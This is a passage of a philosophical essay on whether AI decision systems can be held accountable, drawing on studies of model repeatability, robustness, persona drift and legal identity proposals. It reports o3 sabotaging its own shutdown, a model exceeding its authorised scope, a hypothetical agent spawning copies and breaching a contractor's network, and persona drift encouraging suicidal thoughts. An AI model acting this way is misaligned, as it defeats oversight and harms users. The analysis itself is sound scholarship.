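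If a person's behavior on one occasion correlates with their behavior on another at r = 0.2, averages over n = 20 occasions correlate at about 0.83. So a trait can be real and still be a poor guide to what someone will do next. Knowing a recruiter's traits is therefore more useful to an employer who wants to predict how the recruiter will treat a thousand applicants than to an applicant who wants to predict the decision on a single application.

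Situationism therefore affects the two claims differently. Someone who holds the claim about blame would have to excuse most wrongdoers, and it seems more reasonable to give up the claim. The claim about trust only needs to become narrower. Doris accepts that people can have local traits, such as reliable honesty in exams but not on tax returns, so the best evidence of how someone will decide comes from situations much like the one they will face. (Researchers have begun to vary the situations of language models for similar reasons.)

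### Companies and courts

People also hold institutions to account, although their staff keep changing. A hospital may have to pay for an operation that went wrong ten years ago, even if the surgeon, the managers and the whole board have since left. A court of appeal can overturn a ruling without assessing the trial judge's character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the responsibilities that come with a role as one of several areas of moral responsibility. Whoever runs the hospital's complaints office has to look into complaints, whether or not they are conscientious.

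Institutions may have characters too. A bank that cheats its customers for years, under successive chief executives, seems literally greedy. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's rules for making decisions give it intentions of its own. That may be right, but a bank also has to compensate a customer for a single uncharacteristic error.

A better reply is that institutional accountability depends on the people inside. A hospital cannot regret anything unless somebody there does, and it may pay to settle a legal claim without anyone accepting blame. This is partly right, but the people contribute understanding and a willingness to respond to reasons. A new clerk can find a mistake in an old file and correct it without anyone knowing what she was like last year. The judge with no memory could do the same if the files were good.

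What the institution adds is continuity. It has a name that complainants can find, records, money, and a procedure for reopening a case.

### A revised premise

Premise 2 is therefore too strong as it stands. Lasting traits matter if someone wants to call the teacher a cruel person, but they are not necessary for blaming her for what she did. A more defensible version would be:

*2a. Others can hold a decider accountable only if it is a moral agent, its act reflected its own reasons or its regard for others when it acted, and it can still answer for the act afterwards.*

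The last condition requires some continuity, though records and institutions can supply part of it. The claim about trust becomes a separate premise, which does not mention accountability:

*2b. Nobody should delegate a consequential decision to a decider unless they can predict well enough how it will behave in cases of that kind.*

Critics of delegation can therefore no longer argue that an AI system is beyond accountability simply because its behaviour is unstable. Instability is still a reason not to rely on the system, as it would be with an erratic judge. To satisfy 2b, a defender of delegation has to show that the system behaves consistently enough in the cases it will decide, but not that it has a character.

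## How stable the behaviour of AI systems is

Premise 3 includes the claim that present AI systems have no stable character. If accountability does not require stable character, the claim matters mainly for premise 2b, which rules out delegating to a decider whose behaviour nobody can predict. Researchers can test an AI system's stability in at least three ways. They can give it the same CV twice and see whether the score changes (*repeatability*). They can change something that should make no difference, such as the wording of a cover letter, and see whether the decision changes (*robustness*). Or they can check whether it applies the same values in quite different situations, such as whether a model that penalises an accountant for a career gap also penalises a benefit claimant for sick leave (*consistency of values*). A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Consistency of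 values comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by character.

### The same CV seven times

The hiring audit by Ul Haq and colleagues gives unusually direct evidence of how repeatable recent models' results are. The researchers scored 572 CVs for 11 jobs seven times, with identical wording, using two OpenAI language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two decision models, Jev and an open alternative called Laya. For each job, they averaged each CV's seven scores and took the five highest as a reference shortlist, then counted how many of those five CVs each run left out.

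| Model | Typical spread of a CV's score (out of 100) | "Fit" or "not fit" labels that differed from the CV's usual label | Share of the reference shortlist missing from a run | Places in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 | 5.6% | 29.6% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 | 1.7% | 18.3% | 0.9 |
| Jev | 0.50 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.15 |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

An employer who ran GPT-6.1 Sol only once would therefore miss, on average, about one of the five people it rated highest over seven runs, and would interview someone else instead because of variation between runs.

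Sol's labels and shortlists come from the same scores, but the labels hardly changed. The label depends on whether a CV scores at least 50, and most CVs score well above or below that. When five candidates are shortlisted from a pool of about fifty, the cutoff falls where a point or two can decide who gets in. The same model may therefore be repeatable enough for one decision but not for another.

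Ties inflate the language models' shortlist figures. If two CVs tie for fifth place in a run, the audit counts each as half in, so a CV on the reference shortlist adds half a place to the disagreement even though nobody has overtaken it. Language models produce more ties because their scores are coarser. (A real employer's software would still have to break the tie somehow, and the applicant might lose for a reason as arbitrary as the order of the files.)

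The scoring method also explains some of Jev's advantage. Required skills carry 30 of the 100 points and are scored from 0 to 4, so one level is worth 7.5 points when every criterion counts. If a CV falls between levels 2 and 3, a language model may pick level 2 on one run and level 3 on the next, which changes the score by 7.5 points. Jev expresses the same uncertainty as probabilities, say 40% for level 2 and 60% for level 3, and the formula averages them to give 19.5 points each time.

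An employer could reduce this variation by averaging several scores for each CV. If the runs are independent, the mean of seven Luna scores has a spread of 4.11/√7, or about 1.6 points, which is close to the spread of single Sol scores. At the prices in the audit, seven Luna runs would cost about half a cent per CV.

Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent errors. Laya gave every CV the same score on all seven runs, yet in a separate test on 1,759 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, it distinguished suitable from unsuitable candidates about as well as random guessing. The probability that a suitable candidate outscored an unsuitable one was 52%, compared with an also unimpressive 63% to 65% for the other three models.

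A different drawback of Jev's stability is that any bias in its scores will probably recur. Ul Haq and colleagues added a line with a name to each CV and scored it again. CVs with typically Black names got 0.24 points more on average than the same CVs with typically White names, and those with typically Asian names got 0.11 points less. Women's names gained 0.16 points over men's. These differences are smaller than the spread of Jev's scores on a single CV, but over 572 CVs they were consistent enough for the researchers to distinguish them from chance. The repeat runs used unchanged CVs, so the audit did not directly test whether the differences would recur, but Jev's scores barely move from one run to the next.

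Neither OpenAI model showed a significant difference by name. But Luna's scores vary so much that a bias as small as Jev's would be hard to detect, so this result does not show that Luna is unbiased. Stability also does not make a bias more acceptable. A recruiter who slightly disfavoured certain names every day would have a more stable character than one whose prejudices came and went, but he would not be better for it.

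Language models look more repeatable when people ask them for advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 2,262 social dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action, and sampled 20 answers to each dilemma. Even on dilemmas that split human raters evenly, the models on average gave their more common recommendation over 91% of the time. The instructions told them to commit to one option, and small variations are less likely to change a choice between two options than a ranking of fifty people. The result is therefore compatible with the hiring audit, and it suggests that models are often quite repeatable and that shortlists are a hard test of repeatability.

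### When only the wording changes

An AI system could give the same verdict every time it reads one description of a case, but a different verdict every time it reads another description of the same case. This is a problem for anyone whose case the system decides, because the outcome could depend on how somebody wrote up the case.

To measure it, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four other models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. (Newer models have since replaced all four.)

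Trivial edits to a post, such as changing the weather or cutting a sentence, changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts. That is no more than expected without any edit, because the models failed to give the same verdict three times in a row on the original post in 8.3% of cases. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts (21.3% for a plainer first-person version and 27.3% for a third-person version). GPT-4.1 changed its verdict least often, at 17.2%, and Qwen most often, at 30.2%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all kept the core conflict.

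The third-person retellings reduced blame for both the narrators and the other party, and led to more verdicts that everyone or no one was at fault. One could defend some of these changes, because people leave things out when they tell their own story, and a sensible judge might trust a first-person account less than a neutral report. But if the models had judged this way, the retellings should have helped the narrators, and the models should have blamed the other party more often. The retellings also removed the forum's slang, which may have affected the verdicts more than the change in viewpoint did.

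Whatever the cause, the result is worrying for decisions that rest on written accounts. An insurer might give the model a patient's appeal letter or a clerk's summary of it, and the patient has no say in which.

The changes were concentrated in hard cases. Rewriting changed a model's verdict only 8.9% of the time when it had originally blamed the other party, but 54.0% of the time when it had blamed no one. In one of these latter cases, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea. The researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. The new sentence does tell a judge something about the narrator, so the change is not quite irrelevant, but it seems a poor reason to reverse the verdict.

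The way a developer sets up the question can matter as much as the text of the case. In a smaller test on 100 unaltered posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked the models to explain themselves before giving a verdict rather than after, and 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. The figure for this second change was 11% for Claude but 39% for GPT-4.1, which had been the most repeatable of the four models, so testing repeatability alone would have missed how sensitive it was to the setup. Four models that reason at length before answering, also now dated, changed about 19% of their verdicts in a similar test.

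In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested a more obviously irrelevant change. Borrowing an idea from situationist psychology, they put short descriptions of pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. One set of questions offered two actions, only one of which followed a common moral rule, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. They measured the probability that the model assigned to the rule-following action.

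After an unpleasant description, the probability that Llama-3.2-3B gave to the right action fell by over 30% on average, even when the right answer was clear. Such a drop need not change the model's choice, since a model whose probability for the right action falls from 95% to 65% still favours that action. Llama-3.2-3B is also a very small model, and every kind of description, including pleasant ones, lowered its score, so any extra text may have confused it. The largest model in the study, GPT-4.1, showed no significant shift on two of the three sets of questions. The evidence that irrelevant moods sway language models is therefore much stronger for small models than for large ones, and the study did not include any current large model.

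### Values across situations

Repeatability and robustness concern a single case. The easiest way to find out whether a model has values that carry over from one sort of case to another is to ask it, as psychologists do with people.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve language models standard personality questionnaires, followed by tasks that measure behaviour. These included a card game for risk-taking, a word-association test for social bias, factual questions with confidence ratings, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score sharply but left its tendency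 to give in to the user almost unchanged. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now superseded.

This is a good reason not to vet a model by questionnaire, but it is weaker evidence that the models behave erratically, because a model could play the card game the same way every time and still describe itself wrongly. The questionnaires may also have been poorly suited to predicting behaviour, since broad traits such as agreeableness only weakly predict particular acts in people too.

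In June 2026, several of the same researchers took up this objection in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked eleven models about the specific behaviour to be tested, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in this game. When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour fairly well. The average correlation for risk-taking, honesty and giving in to others was 0.40, not far below the correlation of about 0.47 between people's intentions and their behaviour. Broad personality traits still predicted almost nothing.

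The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. This is closer to the situation of an employer, who might question a model once and then use it on thousands of applicants. The correlation for honesty (measured by how well confidence matched accuracy) fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for giving in to others it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Across all the tasks, the correlation stayed clearly positive in only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B.

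The text that a language model continues in a conversation includes its own earlier answers. If it says in a questionnaire that it will resist pressure, that statement can therefore influence what it does later in the same conversation, but not in a conversation that leaves the statement out. In support of this, Kocielnik and colleagues found that how far a model gave in to others when the conversation included the questionnaire did not help to predict how far it gave in when they removed it (a correlation of −0.02).

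The most stable behaviour in the study was bias on the word-association test, where the same correlation was 0.98, so stability alone does not count in a model's favour. The more strongly a model's answers expressed an intention to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting tended to be.

Some stable tendencies look more like principles. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave twelve language models cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one of them has drunk heavily, taken drugs, smoked or eaten badly. The models held that patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale against 4.42 for people. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models mostly chose between the patients at random and agreed that allocating by past behaviour would be unfair.

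This combination is coherent, since a person can blame smokers for smoking and still think that transplants should not reward good conduct. The pattern also held for lung cancer treatment and hip replacements, and it did not weaken when the researchers let the models reason for longer. Hosseini and colleagues interpret it as a stable normative commitment. It is at least a stable disposition, so a hospital could use it to predict how these models would allocate a scarce treatment, though many patients and doctors might object to those allocations.

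Smaller models can be much less coherent. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) had three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reason within a single moral theory, such as utilitarianism. Each model answered three related questions about a scenario, and the researchers translated the answers into formal logic to look for contradictions. The share of pairs of answers that contradicted each other ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. The questions differed slightly in substance as well as style, so a few of the contradictions may be defensible, but probably not most of the 78%.

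On this evidence, the claim that AI systems have no stable character is too sweeping. Some language models have what Doris calls local traits, such as a consistent refusal to ration kidneys by past behaviour. Models show little sign of broad traits that appear in everything they do, but situationists say the same about people. Local traits are enough for premise 2b if they cover the decisions someone wants to delegate.

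### Drift from the default persona

These tests are all fairly short. In a long conversation, a language model can also slip out of its usual *persona*, the character it displays to the user. Developers normally train a model to appear as a helpful assistant, but the model has learned from text by and about all kinds of characters and can imitate many of them.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure this slipping from inside the model. They used three older open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded as follows:

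1. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each.
2. They recorded the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes while producing text, and averaged them for each role.
3. They did the same for the model in its normal assistant persona.
4. They subtracted the average over all the roles from the assistant's average.

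Researchers have identified a direction in the space of a model's possible activations that they call the Assistant Axis. The further the model's activations lie along it, the more the model behaves as its default self.

They then had other language models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well, which suggests that drift is mostly a response to what the user has just written rather than a slow loss of character. Scoring a CV is the sort of bounded task that keeps a model close to the assistant persona. A system that talks to distressed people about their rejected insurance claims would be more likely to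 drift.

Distance from the assistant persona correlated moderately with harmful answers (between 0.39 and 0.52), but this distance is a crude warning sign. When Lu and colleagues had a model play an angel and a demon, both roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but only the demon role made harmful answers much more likely.

To reduce drift, they introduced *activation capping*, which changes the activations *h* at certain layers of the model:

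h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the model is at 7, the minimum in the formula is 0 and nothing changes. If the model has fallen to 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and moves it back to 5.

With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. That figure comes from prompts that deliberately push a model into a harmful role. The evidence that capping limits ordinary drift consists of individual conversations. In one of them, Llama came to encourage a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this. Capping also requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital that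 rents a model over the internet would have to rely on the developer to apply it.

### Training a stable character

Developers also try to build stability in from the start. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, describing the values and character it wants them to have. The constitution relies mostly on Claude's judgment, with a few absolute prohibitions, and Anthropic uses it to produce and rank training examples. It says that Claude may adapt its tone to the setting or play a part, but that its underlying values should stay the same, as an actor's do from one role to the next. Anthropic concedes in the document that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not turn out as described.

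So the constitution is evidence of what Anthropic is aiming for, and tests are needed to show how far it has succeeded. The studies above cannot settle this, because the Claude models they name, such as 3.7 Sonnet and 4.5 Haiku, came out before the new constitution. They do give some reason for caution about character training in general. Han and colleagues compared six models from before and after the training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The later versions answered personality questionnaires 40% more consistently, but the answers of such models were poor guides to what they did. Lu and colleagues similarly conclude that this training moves a model towards the assistant persona but holds it there only loosely.

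A more recent case concerns actions instead of answers. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had reportedly not stayed reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. For example, a system asked to update one patient's record would overstep its scope if it also changed other records.

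This is evidence against assuming that newer models will be stable because they are more capable. It is also an example of a company applying something like premise 2b to its own product, since a model can stay within its permissions most of the time and still be too unpredictable to release. But the failure does not show that every GPT-6.1 model is unfit for every decision. A model that only reads a CV and returns a score has few permissions to exceed, and its users need to know whether the ninth applicant would still rank ninth if the model scored the same CVs again.

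## Whether the model, a running copy or a persona would be held to account

Under premise 2a, others can hold a decider accountable only if it can still answer for its act afterwards, so something must persist from the act until then. With people, it is rarely hard to say what persists, because the person who acted still has the same body and usually remembers the act. It is unclear what would have to persist in an AI system.

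Suppose a woman asks her health insurer to pay for physiotherapy. The insurer's claims assistant, a language model presented to customers as Cora, misreads a date in her file, concludes that her injury is older than her policy and denies the claim. Two months later, the insurer replaces the model with a newer version but keeps the name. The woman then challenges the denial. A court might make the insurer pay, but that would not settle whether any part of the AI system that denied her claim still exists to be blamed or sanctioned.

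### Five candidates

The *weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and every copy of the model uses the same ones. A running copy is a machine computing with those weights. A conversation is a single exchange with the model, whichever machines do the computing. The persona is also distinct from the product name, since the insurer may give a new model the old name but fail to reproduce the old persona.

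| Candidate | What lasts from March to June | What a sanction would change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file, if someone keeps it | Retraining would alter every later copy |
| Running copy | The machine, now busy with other work | Switching it off would move the work elsewhere |
| Conversation | The transcript | Very little, because the exchange is over |
| Persona | Similar habits, if the new model has them | New training or instructions could alter the habits |
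| Product name | The name and its reputation | Customers might leave, or the insurer might change the name |

The weights last best, but it would be strange to blame them, because the March conversation did not change them and the same file may have handled thousands of other claims correctly. If the culprit is that exact set of numbers, retraining also replaces it with a different one. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses a further objection from the philosopher David Chalmers, that one model behaves so differently across contexts that no single character fits all of its behavior.

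A running copy does not correspond to a single decision either, because one machine can process many conversations at once, and a conversation can move from a server in New York to others in Texas and California between messages. Sanctioning the machine used to deny the claim would only punish a piece of equipment.

The conversation fits the decision much better, though philosophers disagree about whether even a conversation is a single, continuing thing. Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of the model's computation with the next, and that the lasting conversation partner is therefore an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more passes between the steps. For each fragment of text, the model stores *values*, which carry information, and *keys*, which index it. At each later fragment, it forms *queries*, compares them with the stored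 keys and draws in the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, an older open model, the fragment in position 101 has 64,000 such links to earlier text (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier fragments). Each link carries 128 numbers.

The model computes all of that information from the text and the weights. An insurer that kept the March weights, the settings and the complete text of the exchange could therefore rebuild, almost exactly, the model's state when it denied the claim, and ask it the woman's questions. Its answers might not describe what really produced the denial. A new model could not be restored to that state, because it cannot use keys and values computed with different weights. It would have to read the transcript afresh, as a new clerk reads a predecessor's file.

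Chalmers thinks a user talks to a *thread*, which can survive a change of model if the new model takes over the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin would instead count one mind for each model. If people held the thread accountable, it would matter whether the woman reopened her March conversation with Cora in June or started a new one. That is hard to accept, since her complaint is the same either way.

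### The argument from missing continuity

Benj Edwards, a technology journalist, argues in *The Personhood Trap* (Ars Technica, 2025) that a chatbot's promise binds nobody. Whatever "I" refers to is gone once the response is complete, and the next conversation starts from the same model with no connection to earlier commitments. In his view, a memory feature does not change this, because it only adds stored notes to the model's input.

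Deb Roy, who works on language and machines at MIT, argues in *Words Without Consequence* (The Atlantic, 2026) that people who give their word put something at risk, such as their reputation or a friendship. In Roy's view, a chatbot can advise, promise and apologise fluently, but it bears no consequences if what it says is false.

These arguments call for different remedies. Edwards's point is mainly about memory and causal connection. But the judge with no memory can correct yesterday's ruling using only notes, so Cora may be able to correct the denial that way too.

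Roy's point holds even if Cora remembers everything. The list of penalties on the judge's desk works because she is the one who would face them. The insurer could put the same list in Cora's instructions, and the model might well become more careful. But it would be responding to a sentence about penalties, and nothing bad would happen to it if the sentence were false. So better records can make an AI system more answerable without giving it anything to lose.

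### Whether a persona is enough

One reply to Edwards is that the persona carries over between conversations. An older view treats a language model as a simulator that can play an enormous range of characters, none of which lasts. The *persona selection model*, which Beckmann and Butlin trace to work by Marks and colleagues (2026), among others, gives a special place to one character, the helpful assistant. Later training and the developer's instructions shape this character, and by default the model writes whatever the assistant would write.

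If this is right, the assistant is a profile of dispositions that people can recognise from one conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin find support for this view in *emergent misalignment*. A model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave like a broadly malicious character in conversations unrelated to code. If the model had only a collection of separate habits, it would be surprising if changing one changed so many others.

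Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates for an AI mind, the persona within a single conversation and the persona that a given model displays across many. They think neither is easy to dismiss. On the second view, Cora could count as one individual across all the March conversations, although she would presumably have ended in May along with the old model.

A recognisable profile still does not seem enough for blame. Suppose a human claims handler had denied the physiotherapy, and in June the woman met his identical twin, who has the same job and is just as careless with dates. She might reasonably want the twin kept away from her file, but she could not blame him for what his brother did. Similarity between conversations is a good basis for prediction, and hence for premise 2b, as long as the persona does not drift, but it does not justify blaming the persona in a later conversation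 for a decision made in an earlier one.

The comparison is a little unfair, because retraining a model changes how the persona behaves in every later conversation, whereas retraining one twin does not change the other. It therefore makes sense to correct the persona, but an engineer can do so without thinking that it deserved anything.

### Giving AI systems an identity in law

If nothing in the technology is naturally suited to being held to account, the law could perhaps create something that is. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identity the law might establish. *Thin* identity ties each action of an AI system to a human or company behind it, much as banking rules tie payments to known customers. *Thick* identity sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward and punish them directly.

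Thin identity is easy to establish in Cora's case, because the insurer's name is on the letter. It is harder in their article's opening story, set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection, and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents come to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the models stopped running long ago, and nobody claims the copy that approved one of the routes.

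The case for thick identity is that owners cannot foresee or watch everything their systems do, so it would help to deter the systems too. Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain what that would take. Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both and should treat them as one agent. Which unit to sanction therefore depends on what the possible units want, which is very hard to find out for copies of a model.

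There is a little evidence on whether models extend self-interest to their copies. In tests by Palisade Research, cited by Arbel and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. The models might also have been writing what fits a character in danger, because the prompt cast them as one.

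They avoid the question by proposing the *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and appear in court. One AI system gets a secret digital key to act for the company and can grant others limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Each action carries a digital signature that investigators can trace. The company cannot defend itself by claiming that a copy exceeded its authority, because the copies have no legal existence apart from the company.

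Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from this arrangement. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so whichever system holds the key should share wide permissions only with systems that have the same goals. Companies that share permissions carelessly will waste their assets and go bankrupt, and the companies that survive will be those that behave like a single agent.

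This might work for long-running agents that manage budgets. It would work less well for Cora, who reads claims and has no evident use for money. If Cora belonged to an A-corp, the woman would have someone to sue in June, and the signatures would show which system denied her claim. But any damages would matter to the owners and give them a reason to fix the model, so the accountability would come from the thin part of the proposal.

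*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* starts from a different precedent, the arrest of ships. Courts can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, even if its owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies, and nobody has to believe that the ship is guilty. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's funds or stop its software from running when no owner can be found.

Because a court can only seize funds that exist, the paper suggests *registered capital*, money or insurance that an agent must have before it may operate. The idea is based on the Roman *peculium*, a separate fund that a slave owner could grant a slave for doing business. The owner's liability was capped at the value of the fund. Such a cap is a serious weakness when one fault affects many people. If Cora's misreading of dates leads to 2,000 wrong denials worth $5,000 each, the losses total $10 million, and a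 $1 million fund would cover a tenth of them.

Funds also do little good if the agent can escape its record. A sanctioned AI agent may be able to copy itself and register under a new name, while a person would find it difficult to change their fingerprints and everyone they know.

### Reputation when new identities are cheap

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, work out what cheap new identities do to reputation. In their mathematical model, an agent sells a service again and again, and a better and longer record brings it more business. In each period it can work honestly for a fee, or steal part of what customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. If customers require no deposit, stealing pays at least as well as honesty when

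θv − κ + βV(new) ≥ fv − c + βV(next)

Here *v* is the amount of business the agent handles, θ the share it can steal, *f* its fee as a share of the business, *c* what it spends on good work, and κ the cost of starting again. *V* is the most the agent can earn in future from a given position, which is either a new identity or its current one after another honest period. β, which is less than 1, is the weight it gives to income one period later. The agent cheats if the theft plus its prospects as a newcomer are worth at least as much as the fee, minus the cost of good work, plus its prospects if it stays honest and keeps its identity.

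If a new identity costs nothing and is as good as the old one, κ is zero, the two future values cancel, and the condition becomes θv ≥ fv − c. This always holds because, by assumption, an agent can steal more than it earns in fees, so its reputation no longer gives it any reason to be honest.

The baseline simulations set θ at 70% and *f* at 6%. For an agent that handles $100 of business each period, with β at 0.95, staying honest forever is worth 6/(1 − 0.95) = $120, ignoring what it spends on good work. Stealing brings in $70 at once. If reputations are so slow to rebuild that a new identity is worth only $20 today after all costs, cheating is worth $90 and honesty is better. If customers trust newcomers quickly and the new identity is worth $60, cheating is worth $130 and is better than honesty.

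A good reputation can itself be a temptation, because it brings in more to steal. With no deposit, and if reputations change very slowly, cheating becomes relatively more attractive as reputation grows whenever θ > f/(1 − β). At β = 0.95 the right-hand side is 1.2, so a growing reputation favours honesty. For a less patient agent with β = 0.9 it is 0.6, and the effect reverses. (The agent may still do better by staying honest. The inequality only gives the direction of the change.)

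Gatta and colleagues find that, other things equal, an agent has less reason to cheat if it must start from nothing afterwards than if part of its good record survives, so a cheat should not necessarily keep its old identity. But reputation fails to deter cheating when an agent can start again easily and quickly.

A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats is harder to escape, because the money is gone whatever name the agent uses next. Registered capital could serve the same purpose. But tying up money makes honest work less profitable, and in the model honest agents respond to larger deposits by putting the same or less effort into quality.

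The agent in the model wants future income. As far as anyone knows, Cora does not, but the insurer does, and it can abandon a damaged name as easily as that agent can. If Cora becomes notorious for denying claims, the insurer can relaunch the same software as Nora. Customers would need a register that lists both names under the same insurer to know that the complaints about Cora also apply to Nora.

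## Whether an AI system can be a moral agent

Suppose the insurer kept everything from March, so its engineers can restore the system that misread the woman's file. She could then complain to the system that denied her claim, but it might still not make sense to blame it. Premise 2a requires a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. According to premise 3, present AI systems are not moral agents.

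Philosophers disagree about what moral agency takes, but five conditions come up again and again:

- control over one's acts
- responsiveness to moral reasons
- understanding of what an act means for others
- consciousness, or the ability to feel
- the capacity to be affected by blame

Most healthy adults meet all five, so everyday cases give little help in deciding which ones matter. An AI system might meet only some of them.

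### Control and responsiveness to reasons

Almost everyone agrees that moral agency requires control over one's actions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives the example of someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure and does not deserve blame for it. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, imagines an airline passenger whose neighbour spills coffee on her. She has reason to resent him if he looked at her, smirked and poured, but not if turbulence caused the spill.

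An AI system has control in a modest sense if its output depends on the case it is given. Cora would presumably have approved the physiotherapy if the date in the file had come out right, so the denial was not much like a seizure. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, nevertheless think that present systems lack even basic agency. Their model of a basic agent is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting its course to survive. They argue that AI systems only pursue objectives that people set, and cannot adapt to new situations by themselves.

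A bacterium counts as a basic agent even though natural selection gave it its goal and it can't revise that goal, so having fixed objectives set from outside doesn't rule out basic agency for an AI system. The objection that AI systems don't adapt fits an early chatbot better than a recent system that writes a program, reads the error message and tries something else. But even if these systems are basic agents, that isn't enough to make them moral agents, since bacteria are basic agents too and people don't hold them morally responsible.

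Responsiveness to reasons is more demanding. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an act if it came from a process that is their own and responds suitably to reasons. The process does not have to respond to every good reason, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for doing wrong. A thief who ignores the harm to his victim, but would have stopped for some other good reason, can still be responsible.

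One can test a model for something like responsiveness to reasons by changing a relevant fact. For example, moving the injury to a date after the policy began should change the verdict on the woman's claim. Language models generally respond to relevant facts, but rewording alone can also reverse their verdicts, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found with older models. So they seem partly responsive to reasons, and least so in hard cases. Whether that is enough for moral agency depends on the standard, and people don't always respond to reasons either.

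### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, think something can be a moral agent without free will or mental states. They describe a system by its states and the rules that take it from one state to the next. In symbols, if *s* is the present state, *x* an input and *f* the rule, the next state is

s′ = f(s, x)

The system is *interactive* if an input can change its state, *autonomous* if its state can change without an input, and *adaptable* if the rule *f* can change. A learning thermostat has all three properties. It responds to a cold draught, turns itself down at eleven, and after a few weeks starts warming the bedroom earlier because its owner keeps turning it up.

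Such an agent is a moral agent if it can do good or harm. The assessor sets a threshold for what they can observe, for instance that a baby's room must never fall below 16 degrees. The agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. This rule is harsh, since applied to people it would make a teacher evil for mocking a boy's stammer once in twenty years.

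The verdict also depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the *level of abstraction*, the set of features someone chooses to observe. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so someone observing the weights sees rules that never change, while someone observing only the conversation sees the system respond differently after a user corrects it. Cora could therefore be adaptable at one level but not at another. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to show differences between computers and human moral agents, which suggests that the method does not favour either side.

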